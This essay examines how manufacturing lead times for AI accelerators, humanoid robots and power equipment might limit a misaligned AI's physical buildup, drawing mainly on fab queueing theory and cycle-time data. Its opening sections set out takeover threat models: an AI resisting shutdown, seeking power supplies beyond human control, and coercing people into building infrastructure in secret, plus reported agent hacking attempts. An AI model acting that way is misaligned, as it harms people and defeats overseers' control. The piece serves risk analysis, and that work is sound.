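# Lead times for chips, robots and power equipment as limits on rapid physical buildup by an AI

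## Why delivery times matter to an AI that wants more hardware

A lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the working product. Lead times for AI chips, robots and power equipment run from months to years, and people who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much these delays would slow an AI system trying to acquire more hardware. Software would be little obstacle, since a computer can copy a trained model to another machine in minutes, but factories have to build the chips, robots and generators.

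Published estimates of how long a robot buildup would take range from months to decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, is at the fast end. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view, superintelligent AI will at some point be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly, so it will pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with a human's physical abilities and a world with 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He gave that estimate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR. He based it partly on a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well when he visited in about 2020 but were still not everywhere six years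 later. He could not fully explain why, but he suspected thin profits were one cause, so the case may be a poor guide to how fast a machine that every factory wanted would spread. Cotra thinks the whole process could go much faster. They disagree partly about what future AI will be able to do and partly about factories, which people can already study.

### What the hardware would be for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned AI as one that tends to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a system might give false information, conceal its actions, or resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing its goal. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

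An AI of this kind could want new hardware for several reasons, the simplest being to run more copies of itself. Every running copy occupies chips. Ajeya Cotra points out in the essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AIs could at first fit more copies onto the same machines by making their code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models. Those savings would eventually run out, and further growth would need more chips, buildings and power plants.

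The AI would also need physical labour. Chips fail, pumps wear out and power lines come down, and at present people do the repairs. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that, together with its supporting factories, robots and power plants, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon lose its power supply. Robots are the most obvious substitute for human labour, though Cotra thinks AIs might find another technology first.

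An AI also depends on electricity, and whoever runs the power supply can shut it down by cutting the power. An AI that resists shutdown therefore has a reason to seek generators that people do not control.

The research organisation Forethought says in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that many routes to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world, depend on an AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Faster industrial growth could therefore bring a takeover sooner, according to Forethought. It makes the point in a single line of a rough research note and does not list the routes. The claim also allows for routes that need no new infrastructure, and how much lead times matter for safety depends heavily on those routes.

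### Lead time, cycle time, backlog and capacity

A coffee shop example that the memory-chip maker Micron uses for teaching can illustrate the basic terms. A customer joins a line in ninth place, each drink takes 30 seconds, and the customer leaves after four and a half minutes. If everyone orders on joining the line, those four and a half minutes are the customer's lead time. The shop's capacity is two drinks a minute, and its backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, is nine drinks. The lead time equals the backlog divided by the capacity.

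Cycle time is the time one item spends inside the factory, from the first step to the last, including any waiting between steps. In the coffee shop, it starts when the barista picks up the cup and lasts 30 seconds. If the half-made drink had to wait a minute for the milk steamer, the cycle time would be 90 seconds. Chance and Robinson (2000) define the term the same way for chip factories in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples*, and also count transport between machines.

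Official statistics define the other two terms, capacity and backlog, more precisely. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough inputs to keep the equipment running. A plant with the capacity to assemble 10,000 robots a year will therefore still ship none if the gears do not arrive. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Definitions* includes in backlog only orders supported by binding documents, such as signed contracts or letters of award, so a manufacturer's customers may intend to buy much more than its backlog shows.

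### Three supply chains

The supply chain for computing power begins with high-purity quartz, which specialist firms turn into silicon wafers, thin discs on which a fab (a chip factory) builds transistors and wiring. The fab tests each chip on the wafer and sends those that pass to packaging. This stage is unusually demanding for an accelerator, the kind of chip package that trains or runs AI models, because advanced packaging has to join the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers produce these stacks in a parallel chain with its own wafers, fabs and tests. Server makers then build the accelerators into racks. The GB200 rack in NVIDIA's *Hardware* documentation holds 18 trays with four graphics processing units (GPUs, NVIDIA's accelerators) in each, alongside nine trays of network switches, shelves of power converters and the pipework for liquid cooling. NVIDIA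 counts 1,296 chips in its newer Vera Rubin rack, including the memory. More than 80 partner companies support the rack design from over 350 sites in 30 countries, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-industry conference.

The supply chain for robots looks more like the car industry's. Suppliers make motors, sensors, screws, batteries and reducers. A reducer is a set of precision gears that lowers a motor's speed to give a joint the force it needs. Together with the motor and sensors, it forms an actuator, the unit that moves one joint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of reducers in a humanoid robot at 20 to 40, depending on the design. Few factories make precision reducers in quantity, whereas cameras, bearings and wiring come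 from industries so large that robot makers account for very little of the demand. Opening an assembly plant also involves putting up the building, installing and testing precision equipment, developing the process and training the staff.

Power equipment forms the third chain. It starts with a source of electricity, such as a gas turbine, a large engine or a field of solar panels. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end, and switchgear, made up of heavy circuit breakers, isolates faults. A site that generates its own power can do without the long transmission line but still needs most of the other equipment. Inside a GB200 rack, power shelves convert alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts before it reaches the trays.

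The supply chains also depend on one another. Robots contain chips, chip fabs use a lot of electricity, and accelerators can't run without transformers to supply their power.

### A sample order

To compare the delays, suppose that an AI, or a company acting for it, orders 100,000 new accelerators, 100,000 humanoid robots and 200 megawatts of electric power on the same day. These are illustrative round numbers, large enough to strain suppliers but far smaller than an AI would need to be self-sufficient. In the debate with Lee, Cotra thought that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies.

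The power figure follows from the number of accelerators. NVIDIA gives the consumption of its 72-GPU GB200 rack as approximately 120 kilowatts. The calculation is then:

- 100,000 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per rack ≈ 1,389 racks
- 1,389 racks × 120 kilowatts ≈ 167 megawatts

The racks alone would draw about 167 megawatts. Rounding up to 200 megawatts leaves 33 megawatts, a fifth of the racks' consumption, for cooling, storage, the wider network and losses in the wiring. This total does not include charging the robots. Forethought assumes that robots of the distant future will be as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. Even at that rate, all 100,000 robots would add 10 megawatts.

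With the racks now in production, 100,000 GPUs would need more than 200 megawatts. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, so 100,000 would take 250 megawatts. That figure assumes a set of power-saving technologies called MaxLPS, which NVIDIA says lets a site hold up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. If MaxLPS delivers the full 40%, the same order without it would need about 350 megawatts. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, gives each block of 1,152 GPUs a power envelope of 5 megawatts, or roughly 430 megawatts for 100,000. Some of the spread arises because these figures are design limits for whole sites, not measurements of what the chips draw.

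The accelerators in the order would not be out of proportion to existing projects. A national AI site that NVIDIA and its partners are planning in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, a little over a quarter as many. The robots, however, would amount to about six years of world output at the 2025 rate, which Denain and Rivière estimate at about 16,000 humanoids a year. The order would also require between 2 and 4 million reducers.

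If the suppliers can work on everything at once, the buyer waits only as long as the slowest item takes. The delays add up if one step has to follow another, for example if a robot maker must build a new plant before it can start on the order.

### Two claims to keep apart

Lead times can support two different conclusions. The first is that, with existing factories, a buildup of a given size cannot be complete before a certain date. This applies to any buyer, whether a cloud company, an army or an AI. The evidence for and against it comes from industry, such as how long a wafer takes to pass through a fab and how much a customer can shorten that time by paying more or getting priority. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation and cultural resistance would delay widespread automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities.

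The other claim is that the delay keeps people safe from a hostile AI. A long delivery time does this only if the AI needs the equipment to do serious harm, and if people notice what is happening before the equipment arrives and are able to stop it.

Long lead times could slow an AI's physical buildup without protecting people from the AI. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She also raises the possibility that AIs would manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret. A company could also place the sample order openly for ordinary commercial reasons, wait the full lead time for every part, and then hand the finished site to a misaligned model that it trusted. Conversely, a buildup could go faster than any engineer expected and still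 fail because people saw the construction and cut off the supplies.

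## How much of a lead time is work and how much is waiting

Whether a quoted lead time sets an earliest possible delivery date depends on what happens during it. An order can spend its time in four ways:

- waiting for a production slot, before the factory starts on it
- waiting between steps inside the factory
- in raw process time, the time the item would take if it never waited for a machine
- waiting for the supplier to add capacity, if existing factories have no slots left

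Cycle time includes both the raw process time and the waiting between steps. The four parts of a lead time can overlap, since a buyer may be waiting for a slot while the supplier builds the capacity to provide it.

Even the industry confuses lead time with cycle time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, wrote in 2021 that the lead time for a chip could reach 26 weeks, with up to 20 weeks to make the wafer and six to package and test the chips. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, noted in an explainer that all 26 weeks are cycle time, counted from a blank wafer and excluding any wait for a production slot. A lead time can also be shorter than the cycle time if the supplier keeps stock. The chipmaker Pericom reported in 2013 that it stored some finished wafers and could turn them into packaged chips in three weeks or less.

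### Little's law

Little's law relates the time items spend in a factory to the number of items inside:

cycle time = work in process ÷ output rate

Work in process is everything the factory has started but not finished. Fabs move wafers in lots, usually of 25. In 2017 KLA, which makes inspection equipment for fabs, gave the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering the example of a fab that holds 12,000 lots and processes 4,000 a month. The average lot spends three months in that fab.

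The coffee shop calculation, backlog divided by capacity, is the same law applied to a line of customers. The law holds for long-run averages as long as the fab finishes lots as fast as it starts them, whatever the machines do. A fab can therefore cut its average cycle time only by raising output or holding fewer lots.

Holding fewer lots does not necessarily shorten the customer's wait. Suppose KLA's fab starts fewer lots until it holds only 6,000, and its machines still have enough work to finish 4,000 a month. The cycle time falls to a month and a half, but the lots that the fab held back are now waiting to be started. Because orders and output are unchanged, customers receive their chips no sooner.

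### Why queues grow before a factory is full

According to EmbeddedRelated, cycle time in chip factories is typically three to five times the raw process time, which is how long a wafer would take if it never waited, so wafers spend between two-thirds and four-fifths of their time in the fab waiting. A fab could avoid most of this waiting by leaving its machines idle much of the time. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes lithography machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab at very low utilisation can run at raw process times, and that queues lengthen as utilisation rises. But chipmaking machines can cost millions of dollars each, so owners have a strong reason to keep them busy.

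Engineers call the graph of cycle time against utilisation the operating curve. It rises slowly at first, then very steeply as utilisation nears 100%, because arrivals and processing times vary. If a lot arrived exactly once an hour and the machine took exactly 57 minutes to process each one, no lot would wait, even at 95% utilisation. In a real fab, machines break down, operators are late and furnaces release several lots at once. A queue forms when lots arrive faster than usual. When they arrive more slowly, the machine stands idle and that capacity is lost. A machine at 95% utilisation has only 5% of its time for catching up, so a new disturbance often comes before it has cleared the last queue.

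Kingman's approximation estimates the average wait at a single machine:

W ≈ T × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2

- W is the average time a lot waits before the machine starts on it.
- T is the average time the machine takes to process a lot.
- ρ is utilisation, the rate at which lots arrive divided by the rate at which the machine can process them.
- c_a measures how irregular the arrivals are. It is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals, divided by the average time between arrivals.
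- c_s is the same measure for processing times, including delays from breakdowns.

For a machine that takes an hour per lot on average, the formula gives these waits:

| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Wait if c_a and c_s are both 1 | Wait if both are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours | 4 hours 45 minutes |

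Going from 90% to 95% utilisation adds less than 6% to output and more than doubles the wait.

Occasional breakdowns are enough to give a machine that repeats the same task a c_s of 1. EmbeddedRelated simulated a bank teller who serves about 90% of customers in just under 22 seconds but sometimes stops for up to nearly three minutes. The stoppages raise both the average service time and the standard deviation to 30 seconds, so c_s is 1. Real machines can have a higher c_s. In figures an STMicroelectronics engineer published in 2001, a metal etcher took 311 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 434 seconds, so its c_s was about 1.4.

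The approximation ignores the fact that most steps in a real fab have several interchangeable machines, so one breakdown causes less delay. It also ignores the fact that wafers return to the same machines for layer after layer, so a pile-up can delay the same lots again later. IBM data from the 1990s were still close to the formula. Total time at a set of lithography machines was 2.5 times the processing time at 70% utilisation and 30 times at 96%. With c_a and c_s both at 1, the formula gives 3.3 and 25. The curve for a whole fab is flatter, because not every machine runs that close to its limit.

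When demand exceeds 100% of capacity, the wait never stabilizes. If two customers a minute join a line and the teller can serve only 1.875, the line grows by 7.5 people an hour and reaches about 720 after four days. A new buyer's wait depends on how long the backlog has been growing, and waits keep lengthening until capacity rises or orders fall.

### Waiting times in a simulated fab

Chipmakers publish little about their own queues, so researchers often use SMT2020, a public simulation of a chip fab. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare ways of choosing which lot to process next. SMT2020's two versions are a high-volume fab that makes two products on 1,071 machines and a high-mix fab that makes ten on 1,265. Both have 106 groups of machines, and a product can need more than 500 steps. The simulation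 includes breakdowns, maintenance, transport, machine set-up changes and steps that process several lots together.

At every machine, super hot lots go ahead of hot lots, and both go ahead of regular lots, which make up most of production. The only exception is for lots that must start their next step within a time limit. The table gives average cycle times in days for the high-volume fab over six simulated months. The standard rules are two common ways of ordering lots with the same priority, and the last column is for a neural network that the researchers trained to order them.

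| Lots | Theoretical, with no waiting | Standard rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super hot (product 3 only) | 24.75 | 33.9–34.0 | 33.6 |
| Hot, both products | 19.65 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| Regular, both products | 17.31 | 70.8–72.6 | 52.2 |
| Hot, product 3 | 24.75 | 34.0 | 33.6 |
| Regular, product 3 | 24.75 | 90.8–93.6 | 63.7 |

Product 3 allows a more direct comparison of hot and regular lots than the averages for both products, because the product mix differs between the two kinds of lot. Under the standard rules, Product 3 took 34 days as a hot lot and 91 to 94 days as a regular one. Waiting took up just over a quarter of the hot lot's time and nearly three-quarters of the regular lot's. Super hot lots were no faster than hot lots, so about nine days of waiting remained even at the highest priority. One likely reason is that a priority lot still has to wait for broken machines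 to be repaired and for lots already being processed to finish.

The gap depends on the conditions. In the high-mix fab, regular lots of product 3 took 74 to 79 days. When Tassel and colleagues ran the high-volume fab for a year instead of six months, the time for regular lots rose to between 98 and 101 days, while hot lots stayed at 34. That suggests the queue was still growing because the fab was taking in work faster than it could finish it.

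### What priority can do

A buyer with priority can skip most of the wait for a slot and, as the simulation shows, much of the waiting between steps. Priority does not shorten raw process time, so an eight-hour furnace step takes eight hours for every customer. The computer company Commodore owned the fab that made its chips, so it could put its own projects first. One of its chip designers recalled a standard time of six to eight weeks, or two to three weeks for a rush job. The fab finished one video chip in little more than a week to have it ready for a trade show in January 1982. Those chips had about seven mask layers and were far simpler than an accelerator.

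But priority does not add capacity, so other customers wait longer. EmbeddedRelated compares hot lots to ambulances, which get through traffic faster but slow down everyone else. Suppose a machine runs at 90% utilisation, takes an hour per job on average, and has c_a and c_s both equal to 1. With no priorities, the average wait is nine hours. Now suppose one buyer's jobs, which make up a share p of the machine's output, go to the front of the queue without interrupting the job in progress. Standard queueing theory gives that buyer an average wait of 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9p) hours and everyone else a wait ten times as long.

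| Priority buyer's share of output | Priority buyer's wait | Everyone else's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 50% | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.7 hours | 47 hours |
| 100% | 9 hours | – |

The average over all jobs is nine hours in every row. A priority buyer with 5% of the output saves about eight hours per job and delays each of the other customers' jobs by less than half an hour. At 90%, the buyer's jobs are mostly waiting behind each other, and at 100% priority saves no time because there are no other customers' jobs to move ahead of. A large priority order would also be harder to hide, because other customers' deliveries would be much later.

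The size of the order also matters because a factory needs time to produce the whole quantity. Even if every humanoid robot maker dropped its other customers, the 100,000 robots in the sample order would take about six years at the 2025 rate of output.

### What money can do

Buyers can pay for priority, with the same limits. They can also pay for more capacity, and a small amount in the right place can greatly shorten a queue. Speeding up the machine in the Kingman example by 10% lowers its utilisation from 95% to 86% and cuts the wait from 19 hours to less than six. If the owner fills the extra capacity with new orders, utilisation rises and the wait grows again. A buyer who cared more about speed than cost could pay a supplier to keep machines free, or own a factory and run it well below its limit.

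It also matters which machine is added or sped up. EmbeddedRelated simulated a bakery in which ovens could handle 36 trays an hour but the next step, a laser that crisps the crust, could handle only 30. Doubling the number of ovens cut 20 to 25 minutes from the time per tray because trays waited less for an oven to start, but maximum output stayed the same. When the bakery was busy, a faster laser helped more.

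Money has less effect on raw process time. Growing a thick layer of oxide on a wafer takes several hours even in a furnace hotter than 1,000 °C. Faster machines help with other steps, and Lercel said in 2017 that lithography machines had gone from 100 wafers an hour to 275. Cycle times kept rising anyway, because new chips needed more steps. Wafers also spend time waiting for the rest of their lot while it is on a machine. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer might need only a minute under the scanner, but that the lot could take 45 minutes because no wafer leaves until all are done. Smaller lots would reduce that delay, but the fab would have to move and set up more of them.

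Once a supplier has no production slots left, a buyer can pay for new machines to expand the supplier's capacity. Those machines come from other factories, which may also have queues.

### What better planning can do

A very capable AI could probably improve planning more easily than the other two levers, since much of it needs no new equipment. The simplest kind of planning is ordering early, or keeping half-finished stock as Pericom did. Inside the factory, planning includes deciding which lot each machine takes next and how to prevent disruptions. Reducing disruptions can shorten waits considerably. In the Kingman example, halving both c_a and c_s cuts the wait at 95% utilisation from 19 hours to under five.

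If a machine already runs at its maximum rate all day, reordering the lots in front of it changes which lots wait longer, but not how many the machine finishes. If the lots are all alike, the average wait also stays the same. Scheduling can raise a factory's output only by recovering time that its bottleneck machine loses to set-up changes or to running out of lots.

The trained network in the SMT2020 experiments shortened waits for regular lots. For product 3, it cut cycle time by about 30% over six months and about 19% over a year, compared with the better of the two standard rules. It made almost no difference to hot lots, which were already at the front of the queue.

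Gains in a more realistic setting were much smaller. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld et al., 2025) tested a similar method on SMT2020 and on a model of a real fab with more than ten times as many products. In that model, machines of the same type could not all do the same jobs, and experts had already tuned the scheduling rules. The method raised output by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4%. The network controlled only some of the machines, and gains grew with the share it controlled, so 1% is probably not the limit.

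In *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Andelfinger, Bi and colleagues (2025) overloaded the high-mix version of SMT2020 by sending in 25% more wafers. Each week, their neural network chose which machines to speed up, make more reliable or assign to different steps. The average cycle time was 59.1 days with the network, 60.2 with a simple rule and 60.5 with no changes. Output was about 2% higher with the network than with the simple rule.

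The best result for planning comes from *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026). In simulations built on real industrial data, trained schedulers raised output by 15% to 18% over a first-in-first-out rule. But most of that gain needed no AI, since always taking the shortest job first raised output by 14%. Average machine use also rose by 11% to 13%, so the first-in-first-out rule had been leaving machines idle. In the SMT2020 tests by Stöckermann and colleagues, however, the shortest-job rule produced about a fifth less than first-in-first-out.

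All of these results come from simulations, and a future AI might schedule much better than the networks in them, but its factory still could not produce faster than the bottleneck machine allows. Better scheduling therefore helps most in factories that run badly or have idle machines. It helps much less in well-run factories that are already full, which are also the most likely to have long queues.

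### The head-of-queue test

A useful question about any quoted lead time is how long the buyer at the head of the queue would wait. For a small order, that buyer would wait for the raw process time plus any waiting that priority cannot remove. For a large order, the wait also includes the order size divided by the factory's output rate.

In the high-volume SMT2020 fab, a customer might be quoted three months for product 3, but the customer at the front of the queue gets it in 34 days. Similarly, if a manufacturer quotes four years for a machine it can build in one, the other three years are spent waiting behind other orders, and a buyer with enough money or influence might be able to skip that wait. If the wait is still long at the front of the queue, as it is for the 100,000 robots, the buyer needs a faster process or more factories.

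## From blank wafer to working AI accelerator

Even the buyer at the front of the queue has to wait while factories make the accelerators. A mask shop first turns the chip's design into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A fab then uses the masks to build the processors.

Memory makers can produce the HBM at the same time, and the racks' metalwork, the cooling equipment and the building can also be ready in advance. But packaging, board assembly, rack assembly and installation each have to wait for the stage before.

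One company, TSMC of Taiwan, does most of the work on the processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and later. Names such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres (nm) once described the size of a chip's features but are now labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

### Masks and new designs

Making a mask takes a week or two. In a survey that Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017, the average was 7.3 days for the 28 nm generation and 12.8 days for 16 and 20 nm, and mask makers expected 9.5 days for 10 and 7 nm. The slowest step is drawing the pattern with an electron beam. A new machine with 262,144 beams had just cut that step from 30 hours to 10.

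A chip needs dozens of masks, but the fab can start on the lowest layers while the mask shop is still making the masks for the upper ones. For the sample order of 100,000 accelerators, this stage takes no time if the buyer chooses a model in production, because its masks already exist.

An AI that wanted chips of its own design would need new masks and have to wait for the yield ramp, in which the fab raises the share of working chips to a commercial level. The Semiconductor Industry Association put this at about 24 weeks in 2021. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives about a year for today's advanced chips, counted from when the designer hands over the finished design.

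### Why wafer processing takes months

A fab builds a chip as a stack of patterned layers. For each layer, it does roughly the following:

- cleans and polishes the wafer
- adds material, such as a metal or an oxide, or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts
- coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the mask's pattern onto it
- etches away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed, then strips off the film
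- heats the wafer to repair the crystal
- measures the result

The order of the manufacturing steps varies, and some layers need several rounds of the same step. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts up to 1,400 steps for a wafer. A fab can have thousands of wafers in progress at once, but it has to build the layers of each wafer one at a time, because each layer sits on top of the last.

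Engineers therefore estimate cycle time from the number of layers:

cycle time = mask layers × days per mask layer

A chip with 80 mask layers takes 120 days in a fab that averages 1.5 days per layer. The days per layer include waiting, so they depend on how busy and how well run the fab is. In 2017 Robert Leachman put the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best fabs at 0.8, a rate at which the same chip would take 64 days. EmbeddedRelated compared several older estimates and put the figure at 1 to 2 days per layer, with the upper end more likely.

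Each generation of chips has had more layers. A 28 nm chip had 40 to 50, and Leachman expected a 7 nm chip to have 80 to 85. One reason was that scanners of the time could no longer print the smallest features in a single exposure, so fabs split one pattern between two or more masks and repeated the exposure and etching for each. A single pattern could take 60 operations.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, can print many of these patterns in one exposure. ASML estimated that it would save at least a month at 7 nm. The extra layers in newer chips then used up some of that saving. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a presentation by Rapidus executive Ishimaru (2024), shows 6.5 times as many EUV masks at 3 nm as at 7 nm.

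### Cycle times at 3 and 2 nanometres

TSMC does not publish its cycle times. In *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, SemiAnalysis put them at about three months for the 5 nm generation in 2021 and expected 3 nm to take much longer. TSMC's chief executive said at the time that the company would start volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2022 but would not see revenue from them until early 2023 because of the long cycle time.

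*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that at a conference in August 2025, the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus gave 120 days as the typical cycle time for 2 nm chips. Rapidus was advertising a faster process, so it had a reason to choose a high figure for its rivals.

Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, from early 2026, says that fabrication and packaging at TSMC together take around four to six months, or 17 to 26 weeks. Epoch AI's figures for the stages after the wafer leaves the fab add up to 9 to 12 weeks. As a rough check, subtracting about ten weeks from the middle of Culpium's range leaves 12 weeks to fabricate the wafer, and subtracting nine from the top leaves 17. A range of 12 to 17 weeks therefore seems reasonable for the newest chips, with Rapidus's figure of 120 days at the slow end.

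The Semiconductor Industry Association gave similar figures in 2021. It said a finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing add six weeks, which brings the longest cycle time to 26 weeks. The association mistakenly called this a lead time.

Lead time is much longer than cycle time when fabs are full. According to Culpium, TSMC's customers now have to pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. With a 26-week cycle time, that makes the lead time about a year.

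### Rapidus's attempt at a faster fab

Rapidus, which a group of Japanese companies founded in 2022 with heavy government support, wants to cut the 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots. If a 2 nm chip has 80 layers, 50 days would mean 0.6 days per layer, which is faster than the best fabs of 2017, and 15 days would mean 4.5 hours per layer.

The plan depends on processing every wafer one at a time. Most fabs use single-wafer machines for some steps and batch machines, such as large furnaces, for others. At a batch machine, wafers wait for a batch to fill, spend hours in the machine, and then arrive together at the next step, where they form another queue. A single-wafer machine can start as soon as one wafer arrives, and it sends a steadier flow to the next machine. It also makes smaller lots more practical, so each wafer spends less time waiting for the rest of its lot.

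Ishimaru's slides include a simulation of both changes. Replacing all batch machines cut cycle time by 40% with the usual lots of 25 wafers, and by 60% with lots of 13. Going from 120 days to 50 would be a 58% cut. But the simulation comes from a 2000 conference paper, when chips had far fewer layers, so it is better evidence that these changes shorten cycle time than of exactly how much.

The 15-day target for hot lots is harder to explain by shorter queues alone. If cycle time is three to five times raw process time, which is typical according to EmbeddedRelated, a wafer that takes 120 days needs 24 to 40 days of processing. Meeting the target would therefore require faster processing as well as almost no waiting. Replacing long furnace steps would help, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some single-wafer machines produce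 less than the batch machines they replace, which makes chips more expensive and could even lengthen cycle times. A fab would have to buy more machines to compensate.

Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had working 2 nm transistors by 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Those 24 days are poor evidence that the 50-day target is achievable, because a test transistor does not need all of a complete chip's wiring layers and the new pilot line had few other wafers to cause queues.

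A year later, Rapidus had still published no yield figure and had no customer committed to a large order (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described trouble with SRAM, the fast memory cells inside a processor.

In December Rapidus postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centres until at least the fiscal year beginning in April 2028. It still plans to start making simpler 2 nm chips in the second half of fiscal 2027. These dates come from 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Even if the 50-day target is realistic, it will not shorten the wait for an accelerator ordered in 2026.

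### Memory takes longer than the processor

When a wafer is complete, the fab tests each die (an individual chip on the wafer) with fine probes. A saw then cuts the dies apart. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting, so a processor die is ready for packaging about 13 to 21 weeks after the fab starts on the blank wafer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer. A memory maker first produces ordinary-looking memory wafers, then thins the dies and stacks them on a base die that controls them. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) described stacks of eight memory dies, with stacks of 12 on the way. The memory maker usually packages and tests each stack as a unit before shipping it, according to *Five Fun HBM Facts* (mkwsemiconductors).

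In 2024 the market research firm TrendForce estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging. TweakTown, which reported the estimate, added that this was one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the standard memory in servers. These figures roughly match a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, which gives about five months for standard memory and says HBM could take longer.

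If the processor and memory factories started on the same day, finished processors would wait at least five weeks for their memory. Accelerator companies avoid this by ordering memory early and keeping some in stock. A buyer who sped up only the processor would gain nothing unless finished memory was available.

### Packaging and final test

TSMC's main form of advanced packaging, CoWoS, places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. The interposer then goes onto a larger substrate that connects the package to a circuit board. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in total. When a package fails, the processor and memory usually have to be thrown away, so both are worth testing beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that 95% to 99% of packages made with the older version of CoWoS are good.

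Epoch AI also needed to know how long before a sale each component was used, in order to work out which companies were consuming the world's supply. It assumes these lags:

| Component | Starting point | Time until the accelerator's sale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Wafer complete | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks |
| HBM | Memory enters packaging | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| CoWoS | Packaging starts | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |

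These are rounded assumptions for a model, and Epoch AI warns that timing varies between chips and companies. They also leave out the time needed to make the components. The eight weeks for HBM, for example, come on top of the six months or more the memory maker takes to produce it.

### Boards, racks and installation

Accelerators go from the packaging plant to companies that mount them on boards, and then to server makers, which build the racks. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported that board and server makers were receiving sample chips for the first GB200 racks in September 2024 and expected to ship those racks in early December. That gap of two to three months is probably longer than a repeat order would need, because the companies were still learning to build and test a new design.

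Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that it took about nine months (39 weeks) from placing wafer orders to delivering finished computing products, according to a news report reprinted by Engineering Review. Wafer processing, testing and packaging account for 21 to 29 of those weeks, which leaves 10 to 18 weeks for everything else.

The rest of the nine months probably included a wait for new production slots as well as assembly. Huang was talking about restarting production of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. US export rules had stopped its sale in April, and Nvidia had given up its production slots. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had since assigned them to other chips.

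At the data centre, technicians connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. They then run it at full load for days or weeks, a test called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before real work begins. If the building and its power supply are ready, a reasonable assumption for the sample order is four to eight weeks for boards and racks, and another two to four for shipping, installation and burn-in.

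### Die banks

A company can shorten the wait by having some of the work done before anyone orders. One way is to keep a die bank, a store of finished but unpackaged chips, often still on their wafers. Chipmakers also store half-processed wafers, according to EmbeddedRelated. Pericom could turn stored dies into packaged chips in three weeks, but needed five weeks when starting from half-processed wafers.

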